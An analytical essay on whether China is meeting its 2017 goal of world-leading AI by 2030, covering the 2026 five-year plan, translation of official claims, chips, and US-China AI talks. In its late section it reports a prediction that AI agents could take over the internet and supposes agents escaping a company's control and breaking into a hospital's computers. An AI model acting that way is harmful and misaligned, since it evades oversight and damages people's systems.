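The case that China kept its promise of "some" world-leading technologies and applications rests partly on DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was about as good at mathematics and programming as o1, which OpenAI had released in full the month before. Anyone could download R1, and it was arguably the best downloadable model in the world at the time. It impressed so many people abroad because DeepSeek had built it despite the chip controls.

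DeepSeek's R1 had matched a leading American model on some tests. In the 2017 plan's terms, this is closer to the 2020 goal of keeping pace with the world's advanced level than to leading the world. R1 did lead among openly available models, and the 2025 goal was only a partial lead. China could also point to applications such as connected electric cars, so that goal was easy to meet.

Xi's own remarks are the most useful evidence on whether China met the plan's goal of "major breakthroughs" in basic theory by 2025. In April of that year, three months after R1 had made DeepSeek famous, he spoke of gaps and told the Politburo that China still had to achieve breakthroughs in basic theory. He may have wanted to keep officials from becoming complacent, but he would hardly have said this if he thought China had already met the goal.

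The government made uneven progress on laws and safety. By the end of 2023 it had issued rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, which together could count as a first system of regulation. The plan also promised that China would be able to assess and control AI safety by 2025, but in August 2025 the State Council was still telling officials to "establish and improve" systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies, and to prevent dangers from models whose workings nobody can inspect.

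## 2026: the new five-year plan and how far China is from the goal

On 12 March 2026 the legislature approved the fifteenth five-year plan, the last before the 2030 deadline for AI. Like the Central Committee in October, the drafters repeated the promises to meet the carbon-peak and military goals "on schedule". They made no such promise about AI, either in the main objectives or in the chapters on industry, science and digital technology. The plan was the obvious place to repeat the AI goal if the leadership had wanted ministries and provinces to treat it as an order.

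### What the planners ask of AI

The new plan still uses some of the 2030 goal's vocabulary, but for other things. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, calls for "world-class" ports, airports and petrochemical plants, but not for world-leading AI. In 2017 the goal was for China itself to be an innovation centre, while the new plan uses the term for places inside the country. Beijing, Shanghai and the area around Hong Kong and Guangzhou are to be international centres of science and technology, and the government will build national AI innovation hubs.

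The plan comes closest to promising a rank in its objectives for science as a whole, which call for China to secure "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" by 2030. The Central Committee's October recommendations, on which the plan is based, use what is probably the same Chinese phrase, officially translated as keeping pace or leading. "Co-leading" sounds stronger, but China could meet either version by drawing level with other countries in a few more fields, and AI need not be one of them.

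The new plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's collection of specialist comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The planners want faster breakthroughs in AI's basic theory, high-performance AI chips, new model designs and cheaper computing for small firms. They also want research on interpretability, which means finding out why a model gives the answers it does. China is to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", and companies and researchers are to explore pathways towards "general AI", the ambiguous term that the Politburo used in 2023. "Explore" is one of the milder verbs in the chapter, which often uses "accelerate".

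None of the plan's twenty main indicators measures AI. The closest is the share of GDP from the core industries of the digital economy, which include telecoms as well as AI. This share is to rise from 10.5 per cent to 12.5 per cent by 2030, but the target is expected rather than binding. The eight binding indicators cover schooling, carbon intensity, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy production. All three innovation indicators are expected targets, including growth of more than 7 per cent a year in research spending.

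The plan sets numerical targets in other fields, including about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power, at least 100 gigawatts of offshore wind and 500,000 base stations for an advanced form of 5G. It gives no figure for computing power, AI chips or the quality of Chinese models. Its box on AI Plus lists six fields for the programme but leaves out the usage rates of 70 and 90 per cent that the State Council set in August 2025. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati had already described those rates as signals to officials and firms about where to put their effort, not as actual targets.

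In March, officials said they aimed to expand China's AI-related industry to more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of 2030, according to Liu's CNN report, *China doesn’t want to catch up with the US in tech*. The State Council's 2017 plan gave the same figure and year for AI-related industries, though it isn't clear whether the officials were counting the same industries. If they were reviving the old target, they brought back a goal that statisticians can measure but not the goal for China's rank.

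### Subdued or confident?

Early readers of the plan disagreed about its tone. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Chen (2026) called the plan "remarkably subdued" on AI and found this curious because Chinese companies were doing so well. Liu took the opposite view in his headline and quoted Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who said that China wanted to lead in a number of technologies "for the first time", after always concentrating on catching up. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), an extract from a news article, quotes Meicen Sun of the University of Illinois, who sensed that Chinese science policymakers felt there was now "a real chance we can be a true leader".

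Wang's "for the first time" does not hold for AI, since the State Council had promised world-leading AI nine years earlier. Sun seems to be right about confidence. The 2017 plan acknowledged wide gaps in theory, algorithms and chips before stating its goal, while the 2026 plan hardly mentions that China trails anyone in AI.

Some of the more excited reports also got details wrong. According to MIT FutureTech, China has pledged "extraordinary measures" in its bid to become a global leader in AI and quantum technology. The plan reserves such measures for chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biological manufacturing. AI appears in the next section, among the frontier fields where the state will strengthen research. The plan's language is urgent about products that foreign governments can cut off, and much calmer about AI itself. Liu also reported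 that the plan promises to build very large computing clusters, but it promises only to study whether they are feasible.

Chorzempa found the plan strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan. Washington wants "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", while Beijing talks of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". Both governments do want to move fast and see AI as a contest, but the Chinese phrases come from an opening chapter about the country's general situation, and the planners never say that China should dominate AI. Chorzempa also noted the common view that American laboratories are racing towards human-level AI while Chinese ones are "fast followers" who spread open models, which anyone can download.

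Paul Triolo, who helped translate the 2017 plan, gave what seems the best short description of the new one. He wrote that AI is no longer one priority sector among many but "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". On that view, Chen and Liu could both be right. The planners are very ambitious about how widely China will use AI and how little it will depend on foreign suppliers, but they say little about whether its best models will beat America's.

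This reticence may not tell us much about what Chinese companies will do. Jeremy Wallace, who studies Chinese politics at Johns Hopkins, points out in the DigiChina collection that Beijing tends to promise less on clean energy than it delivers. China added 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in 2025, far more than the plan for those years implied. If AI planners have the same habit, a cautious plan could precede five years of very fast progress. They may have other reasons for caution. Arcesati notes that Chinese officials have begun to discuss the jobs AI could destroy, and that they are worried about the electricity and water its data centres use.

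### "Now leads the world"

A week before the legislature approved the plan, the National Development and Reform Commission gave legislators its *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026). The English text says that China "now leads the world" in research, development and application in fields such as AI, biomedicine, robotics and quantum technology. Taken literally, this would mean that China had achieved much of the 2030 goal five years early.

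The Chinese text is weaker. The version submitted to the legislature, the National Development and Reform Commission's *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), uses the phrase 走在世界前列 (*zou zai shijie qianlie*), "to be in the front ranks of the world". This is closer to the 2017 plan's goal for 2020, which was for China's AI industry to join the leading group, than to its goal for 2030, which uses the stronger word 领先 (*lingxian*), "leading" or "ahead".

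Premier Li Qiang used the same Chinese phrase in his work report that day, according to China Information News (2026), the statistics bureau's newspaper. *China Sets Greater Sci-tech Strength Goal* (Wang, 2026), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, translated it as "led the way". Both English versions were bolder than the Chinese, and CNN quoted the stronger one. In 2017 English readers also received a bolder promise than Chinese readers, but mostly through translations by foreigners, whereas in 2026 the government supplied the bolder translations itself.

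The planners do use 领先 about AI once in the Chinese report, to describe open models as leading globally. Li told the legislature that Chinese large models "lead" (引领, *yinling*, to lead or guide) the world's open-source ecosystem. Chinese officials thus used their strongest words for the part of AI where they had the best evidence. American companies sell access to most of their best models rather than releasing them for download, so a country can lead in open models without having the best model.

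If officials say that China is already in front, the government can more easily claim to have met the 2030 goal or let it drop. It could announce success in any year, and in English it would only have to repeat a sentence from March 2026. No leader would need to explain giving up the goal, because he could say that China had reached it. The Chinese public cannot easily punish a leader for breaking a promise if it cannot tell whether he broke it.

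The claim could also make a retreat harder, because a government that tells its people they are ahead may be embarrassed to accept an arrangement that openly ranks China second. The degree of embarrassment probably depends on what people can see for themselves, and the claim is vague enough that planners could maintain it despite a good deal of bad news. They wrote "fields such as", named no test, and left out basic theory, which the 2030 goal includes.

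### Xi's two speeches in July

On 8 July 2026, Xi called on China to move towards "the goal of building a science and technology power by 2035", which covers more than AI. He was speaking in Beijing at a joint meeting of the national science awards, the two national academies and the association for science and technology. The quotation is translated from the Chinese text printed in Hubei Daily, which uses the term 科技强国 (*keji qiangguo*), literally a country that is strong in science and technology. The official English in Henan Provincial Government's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) again translates this as a "leading" country.

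Xi called 2026 to 2030 a "critical phase for tackling tough challenges", according to China Daily's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). In this account, 2030 is a step towards a goal due in 2035. If Chinese AI still trails America's in 2030, Xi can say that the hard phase is over and the goal is still ahead. Unlike the 2030 goal, he has stated the 2035 goal himself, with its date, in front of the country's senior scientists. But the 2035 goal covers all of science and technology, so a lag in AI alone would not show that he had missed it.

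Xi also told the scientists that China was changing quickly from a participant and contributor in world science into a "pioneer and leader" (开拓者、引领者). He named AI first among the fields that had produced major original achievements since June 2024. But he said China still lacked original innovation in some fields, had the wrong mix of skilled people and got too little from its research spending. He did not name the fields, though his list of achievements suggests that AI was not the worst. He said of the speed of change in AI that the situation "urges us on, and also presses us hard".

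Nine days later he spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which the city first hosted in 2018. The audience included foreign heads of state and government. He said he wanted AI to become a source of power for "common prosperity" and "common security", and called on countries to work together on a "fair and reasonable" system of global governance (China Information News). He also said that people should always use "human wisdom and international consensus" to lead the development of AI (China Information News). For "lead" he used 引领, a verb that is also part of the word for "leader" he had used in Beijing when he described China as becoming the leader of world science.

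The two statements don't contradict each other, because a leading country can also favour common rules. Chinese commentators stressed Xi's concern for other countries. Fudan University quotes one from a state television programme who praised him for "not simply focusing on China's AI development" and for thinking about its direction worldwide. Xi's wording also suited each audience, since talk of leading helps to motivate scientists but would put off the foreign leaders whose support Beijing wants for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new international body that the five-year plan also promotes. He could draw on either speech when he met Trump two months later.

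### Industry and models

By the government's preferred measure, the size of the core AI industry, China has already passed its 2030 goal. The industry reached over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. Shen Jianguang, chief economist of the online retailer JD.com, said in an interview published in the statistics bureau's newspaper (Yang and Wang, 2026) that more than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers were using AI.

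This does not fit well with the other yuan target. The State Council expected related industries to be ten times as large as the core in 2030. At that ratio, today's core industry of 1.2 trillion yuan would go with related industries worth 12 trillion, yet officials are still aiming for 10 trillion by the end of the decade. Either AI has spread to other industries more slowly than the drafters expected, or officials now count some companies as core that they would once have called related. Nobody outside the ministries can tell which, because there is still no official definition of the core industry.

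China does less well in comparisons of models. Chen reported that, as of 10 March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 most capable language models on an index by the company Artificial Analysis. That put China second, behind the United States. This count shows that Chinese companies can build models near the top, but not how close they are to first place, because all seven could be in the lower half of the list.

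A better measure is how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores on an index that combines several tests. At the beginning of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Every model that set a new record in those years was American. The estimate doesn't cover models released later in 2026, and it depends on which tests the index includes.

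If Chinese companies stay seven months behind American ones, they will not be leading in 2030. To lead, they would have to improve faster than American companies, which would take better methods or more computing power. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that a better method can make up for some of the shortage of chips. But American companies can usually copy a method once it is public, and Chinese companies publish more of theirs.

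### Chips and computing power

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the Beijing consultancy Trivium China, told Liu that Beijing does not appear to be "under any illusions" that the country can produce a chip as good as Nvidia's in the next five years. She thinks it hopes instead to gain an advantage in parts of the supply chain, and in future technologies, that are not yet mature. Those five years end in 2030 or early 2031, so if she is right, Chinese officials expect to still have worse AI chips than the Americans at the goal's deadline.

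The government is spending heavily on chips all the same. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that it planned up to 500 billion yuan in extra subsidies for chip companies. It is also giving data centres incentives to replace American chips with Chinese ones, even though Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Arcesati expects China to use foreign chips for the most advanced work while Huawei and others gradually catch up. If China wanted only the best models by 2030, it would probably buy every H200 it could get, but it is accepting some delay so that Washington cannot block its progress later.

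China's official chip statistics are impressive but are a poor measure of its progress in AI. Sun (2026) reported that Chinese factories made 279.8 billion chips in the first half of 2026, 23.1 per cent more than a year earlier. This total includes every kind of chip, so one that controls a washing machine counts the same as one that trains a language model, and simple chips make up nearly all of such a total.

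The planning commission counted about 13.73 million standard racks in use in China's data centres at the end of 2025. A rack is a cabinet for computers, and it can hold either the newest AI processors or ordinary servers, so the count doesn't show how much AI computing power China had. The commission also reported that more than 600 million people were using large language models and that daily requests to them had grown thirtyfold in a year. China evidently had enough computing power to serve a very large public.

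On training the best models, however, Schaefer argues in the DigiChina collection that the new plan is largely an attempt to get more out of the chips China has. The state will pool computing power in a national network and send work to data centres with spare capacity. Officials will also try to stop local governments from building data centres that nobody needs, as many did in recent years to meet digital targets. Organisations that run their own small centres are to move to large cloud companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. She cites an official research institute's estimate that China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States.

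She thinks the government can make the most difference here, because progress in making advanced chips now depends on engineers, and officials can do little to speed up their work. Pooling will probably help hospitals and factories more than it helps a laboratory trying to train the best model in the world, which needs its chips in one place. So the government's most promising computing policy is better suited to spreading AI than to leading at the frontier.

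### What Beijing could declare met

| Part of the 2030 goal | Position in 2026 | Could Beijing declare it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry over 1 trillion yuan | Over 1.2 trillion in 2025 | Yes, already |
| Related industries over 10 trillion yuan | Still an official aim for the end of 2030 | Probably by 2030, depending on what officials count |
| Application world-leading overall | Over 600 million users; more than 30% of larger manufacturers use AI | Yes, with some evidence |
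| Technology world-leading overall | Strong in open models; behind in the best models and AI chips | Only by relying on "overall" |
| Theory world-leading overall | Officials still call for breakthroughs in basic theory | Not convincingly |
| Fuller system of laws, norms and policies | Officials promise to improve AI laws, without a date | Yes, since there is no test |
| "A major" AI innovation centre | One of the two leading countries | Yes, already |
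| "The primary" AI innovation centre | Behind the United States at the frontier | No |

China can most easily claim success on the parts of the goal that it can judge by itself, because its officials choose the definitions and collect the figures. For laws and norms, the government would only need to point to new rules, since nobody has said how many would make the legal system "fuller" than it was in 2025. The planners have asked for several kinds of rules, including stronger security assessments and risk management from an AI system's design to its withdrawal.

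On application, China could find some measure on which it leads the world, such as the number of language model users or factory robots, because it has so many people and factories. Measures per person or per worker might give a different answer, and Arcesati points out that even widespread use doesn't prove that AI has made the economy more productive. But the goal is to lead in application, not productivity, so Beijing could make a respectable case today that China already does.

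Success in technology would be harder to claim. The government would have to argue that China's strength in open models, electric cars and robots outweighs its weakness in chips, which the word "overall" in the goal allows. Few official voices in China would disagree, but readers abroad would ask which country had the best model, and on the evidence of early 2026 that would be the United States.

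China's leaders have been most candid about the country's shortfall in basic theory. In April 2025 Xi said that China still had to achieve breakthroughs in AI's basic theory, and the planners called for them again in March 2026. Ben Murphy of CSET notes in the DigiChina collection that a much larger share of research breakthroughs comes from universities and state institutes in China than in the United States, where company laboratories do more. That could help China with basic theory, which universities are good at. But ideas take time to reach companies, so the planners now want companies to have more say in national research projects and more freedom in running them.

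Beijing could plausibly claim to have already met every part of the goal except being "the primary centre". To make that claim believable outside China, Chinese companies would have to release the world's best general model and stay ahead for some time. A Chinese official who read 主要 as "a major" rather than "the primary" could say that China reached the goal when DeepSeek became famous in January 2025.

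## September to December 2026: Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi and Trump planned to meet in Washington, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. In a long essay, he predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Associated Press, in Business Standard, 2026). Two of his main competitors, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, said they agreed with him.

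Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". But he also thought a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted the United States to keep its own lead by continuing to restrict sales of the best chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These positions were hard to combine, and a Chinese official could easily read them as a request that China slow down alongside the United States while staying behind it.

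Relations over AI were already tense. A few days earlier the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, or training their models on the answers of stronger ones, in this case Claude and OpenAI's GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. But on 7 September, in response to reports that the two governments might hold AI talks within weeks, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said they were in communication on the subject (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

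### The reply of 14 September

The Global Times, a state newspaper, responded to Amodei's essay before Chinese diplomats did. Its editorial of Sunday 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and argued that it might look like a plea for global security but was full of measures to contain China.

On Monday the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave a short reply at the regular briefing. Xinhua's Chinese report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), came out that afternoon, and the English one, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), about an hour later. They differ in several places:

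| | Chinese report, in literal translation | English report |
|---|---|---|
| Who had called for a slowdown | Altman and Musk | Amodei, with Musk and Altman agreeing |
| What Guo objected to | "Spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事) | "Fear-mongering" |
| | "engaging in confrontation and malicious competition" (搞对抗和恶意竞争) | "confrontation and vicious competition" |
| What he wanted | AI that is open, inclusive, of benefit to all and directed towards good | "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" |

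The phrase "all kinds of threat narratives" matters most. "Fear-mongering" implies that the fear is exaggerated, while "threat narrative" is less heated and broader. Chinese officials have complained for decades about the "China threat theory", so a Chinese reader could take the phrase to include stories about the danger of China as well as the danger of AI. Amodei had told both kinds, but Xinhua chose the narrower meaning and put "AI threat narratives" in its Chinese title.

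Xinhua also gave Chinese readers less of the story. Its Chinese report put "slow" (放缓) in quotation marks and did not mention Amodei. Neither version mentioned chip controls, though they were presumably what annoyed Beijing most. A reader in China would have thought that Guo was answering two American businessmen who were pessimistic about AI. The Associated Press reported that he was responding to a question about Amodei's essay.

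Guo neither accepted nor refused a slowdown. He did not say that China would carry on at full speed, or that it would slow down if American companies did, and in both versions he criticised no country or person by name. This was fairly mild for a ministry that can be much ruder. Beijing may have wanted to keep the atmosphere calm before the summit and leave harsher language to the Global Times.

Beijing also acknowledged that AI carries risks. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, had recently written an article calling for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and Xi had called the risks "unprecedented" in 2025. Beijing seems to have objected to the people raising the alarm and to what they wanted to do about China.

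### The reasons Beijing gave

Over the following ten weeks, officials and state newspapers gave several reasons for distrusting American proposals on AI:

- Guo said on 14 September that AI bears on the welfare of all humanity, and that spreading alarm and confrontation would disrupt efforts to govern it globally.
- The Global Times saw the call for a slowdown as a disguised attempt to contain China.
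- The Commerce Ministry, in its response to the accusations of distillation, said that the United States was seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".
- China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), published on 12 November, accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.
- Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in late November that every country has a legitimate right to use technology for peaceful purposes. According to El Balad (2026), an Egyptian news site, he warned against stretching the idea of national security, putting up technology barriers and stirring up confrontation between blocs.

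Only Guo and the Global Times were replying to the call for a slowdown, and only Guo was speaking for the government. The others were talking about export controls, distillation or technology in general. But access was a common theme in the complaints. Beijing's spokesmen discussed whether the United States would use safety to keep China from getting chips and models, and hardly discussed whether slower development would make AI safer.

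If Washington wants China to cooperate on the safety of frontier AI while restricting its access to the computing power needed to build it, asked Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" An American official could answer that the two countries cooperated on nuclear safety without sharing warhead designs. That is a fair reply for accident warnings and tests, but a weaker one for a joint slowdown, because China already has fewer chips and would be giving up some of its chances to catch up while the restrictions stayed in place.

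At a New Delhi summit of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa, Xi also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). This would let developing countries use AI without depending on expensive or closed Western systems. Agreed limits on powerful open models would hinder this plan, although Beijing did not make that argument in September.

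None of the five is on record as citing the 2030 goal. It does not appear in Xinhua's two reports on Guo's reply, the passages of the Global Times editorial that the Associated Press quoted, the published summary of the China Daily editorial, or El Balad's account of Fu's speech. Some commentator in state media may well have invoked it, but the spokesmen who answered for Beijing seem not to have needed it. Their silence is weak evidence about motives, since a diplomat would be unlikely to tell foreign reporters that China could not slow down because it had promised to lead the world. It does not settle whether the goal lay behind the reasons they did give.

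### Washington, late September

Chinese and American officials discussed AI as part of the trade negotiations before their leaders met. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid, in-depth and constructive. Three days later, China's Commerce Ministry said they were the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, then in their eighth round, as Yicai reported in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News.

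He Lifeng and Scott Bessent are economic officials who also bargain over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, so Chinese negotiators can raise chip controls in the same talks where Americans raise AI safety. The arrangement also ties the AI dialogue to the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the dialogue might stop too.

Xi's three-day visit ended on 25 September. The two governments then announced an AI dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that describes the dialogue as a way to exchange views on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry listed both items in an eight-point consensus and said the next round would take place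 in November.

Neither side said what would count as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company loses control of AI agents during a test, and they break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Officials in Beijing might think that American spies were responsible, and a quick message from Washington could keep them from retaliating. But the company might not know for days that its agents were to blame, and the American government might prefer not to admit it.

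The two accounts differ on what to call the technology. Trump wants to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it attaches importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but Trump uses the term for all AI. The dialogue's name is therefore not evidence that the two countries have begun to discuss limits on superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

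Nothing in the Washington agreement restricts what companies can build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Beijing was more enthusiastic about talking, and on 28 September it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Two weeks after Guo complained about confrontation, his government was presenting talks with Washington as good for AI's development, not as a way of slowing it.

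### Shenzhen, 19 November

At a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what he wanted from the next meeting. He expected the two countries to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV, reports that he hoped for a channel for reporting risks and an exchange of standards for testing large models, but omits his point about human judgement. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner, about widening cooperation in trade, science and culture.

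On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the American Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Beijing almost certainly noticed the timing, since China Daily had complained four days earlier about this combination of invitations and restrictions.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader since taking power, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act by itself in major military actions. He counted this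 among the main achievements of the trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The Chinese version is broader and vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's sentence could cover chatbots as well as missiles, but it states an aim rather than a rule about what an army may do. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement, so the evidence for it comes mainly from Bessent's interview.

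A ban on fully autonomous attacks would be a frontier limit of the narrower kind. But the understanding Bessent describes leaves difficult questions unanswered. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would check it. A commander could launch a thousand drones that then choose their own targets for six hours. He would have taken part in the decision to attack but not in any decision about whom to kill, and both armies could say they had kept the agreement.

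Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so it can act faster than its enemies. Without clear rules on which decisions people must make, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. The American government has similar ambitions. In September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party.

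Some reports also credited the two leaders with agreeing on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), published by the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, which attributes it to Trump's interview with NBC. As quoted there, Trump says only that he and Xi think such guardrails would be good, and that "we didn't get into the definition". The Reuters and VOA reports on the agreement don't include the phrase, and neither government seems to have published it. Frudd reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump therefore probably said something of the kind several times, but there is no sign of an agreed text.

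On the day of the meeting, Trump had said almost the opposite. In a speech to the other APEC leaders, with Xi in the chair, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI, and that it would not let this happen. He also called AI "almost completely good" and said that people had to be careful with its "bad elements". The statements are compatible if he would accept a private arrangement with Xi but reject one run by an international body. Beijing wants an international arrangement, either instead of a private one or alongside it. Fu told the Security Council that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing technology.

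| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for AI-related incidents |
| Dialogue, September | On risks and benefits; next exchange by November | The same; next round in November |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both countries agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
| Military decisions, November | Humans always involved; no autonomous AI in major actions | AI should remain under human control |
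| Guardrails, November | Trump: "joint guardrails", undefined | Working together to prevent security risks |
| AI chips, November | Controls tightened on 16 November; Nvidia's H200 allowed with a licence | Not mentioned in the statement on the meeting |

Emarat Al Youm (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, lists what else the Chinese statement omitted, including the trade truce and Beijing's promises to buy farm goods. Kuo Yu-jen, who studies China at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, told the paper that the meeting had served Xi's aim of drawing out the process and continuing to talk. This may be true of the AI dialogue too, since Beijing has a reason to put off an agreement if it expects to have better chips in a few years.

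### The dialogue and the G20 in Miami

United Daily News also reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November and that officials were preparing for it within the trade talks. As of 5 December, there seems to be no public report that it happened. The two sides may have met without announcing it or postponed the meeting.

There was still some debate in China about what the dialogue should cover. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary published by the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would go further than Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods, because two governments can compare tests without requiring anyone to run them. Caixin is a private magazine and Abiri speaks for himself, so the article is not evidence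 of official thinking, but it shows that editors in China could publish the idea.

In late November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military uses of AI and a role for the United Nations, according to a second report by El Balad. They also agreed to keep talking about export controls, which matter to China because the Dutch company ASML makes machines for producing advanced chips. Wang had again secured talks on both AI safety and access to technology in one document. China gives up little in a statement with the Netherlands, which is not a rival in frontier AI or a likely enemy in war.

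The next chance for Trump and Xi to discuss AI is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. On 4 December Trump told reporters that China would be represented but did not say by whom, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). He then told Fox News that Xi was coming and that they would meet in Miami, according to two Russian reports, AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) and RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Neither Russian report quotes a Chinese official confirming the trip, though in September both governments said the leaders planned to attend each other's summits.

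Expectations for progress on AI at the G20 summit in Miami are low. The summit's main topics include new technologies, but also cutting regulation, which fits poorly with making new rules on AI. American officials had pared down the agenda by the summer and saw the event mainly as a "backdrop" for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*. The analysts cited by Emarat Al Youm also expect more ceremony than progress.

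### An offer nobody made

The American government never proposed a frontier limit in these months, so Beijing did not have to accept or reject one. Amodei and Altman run companies and cannot commit the United States. The officials who can were not interested. On 13 September Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he said much the same after the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead and must stay ahead, and he called Chinese models dangerous. Bessent did propose a warning channel and an exchange of testing methods to China, but neither would restrict companies. The military rule he proposed would restrict armies, and he said it had "nothing to do with competition".

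The agreements of September and November are poor evidence that China would accept limits on frontier AI, because they required little of either country. Guo's reply in September is also poor evidence that China would refuse, because he was responding to a private citizen's proposal that came with a demand for continued chip controls.

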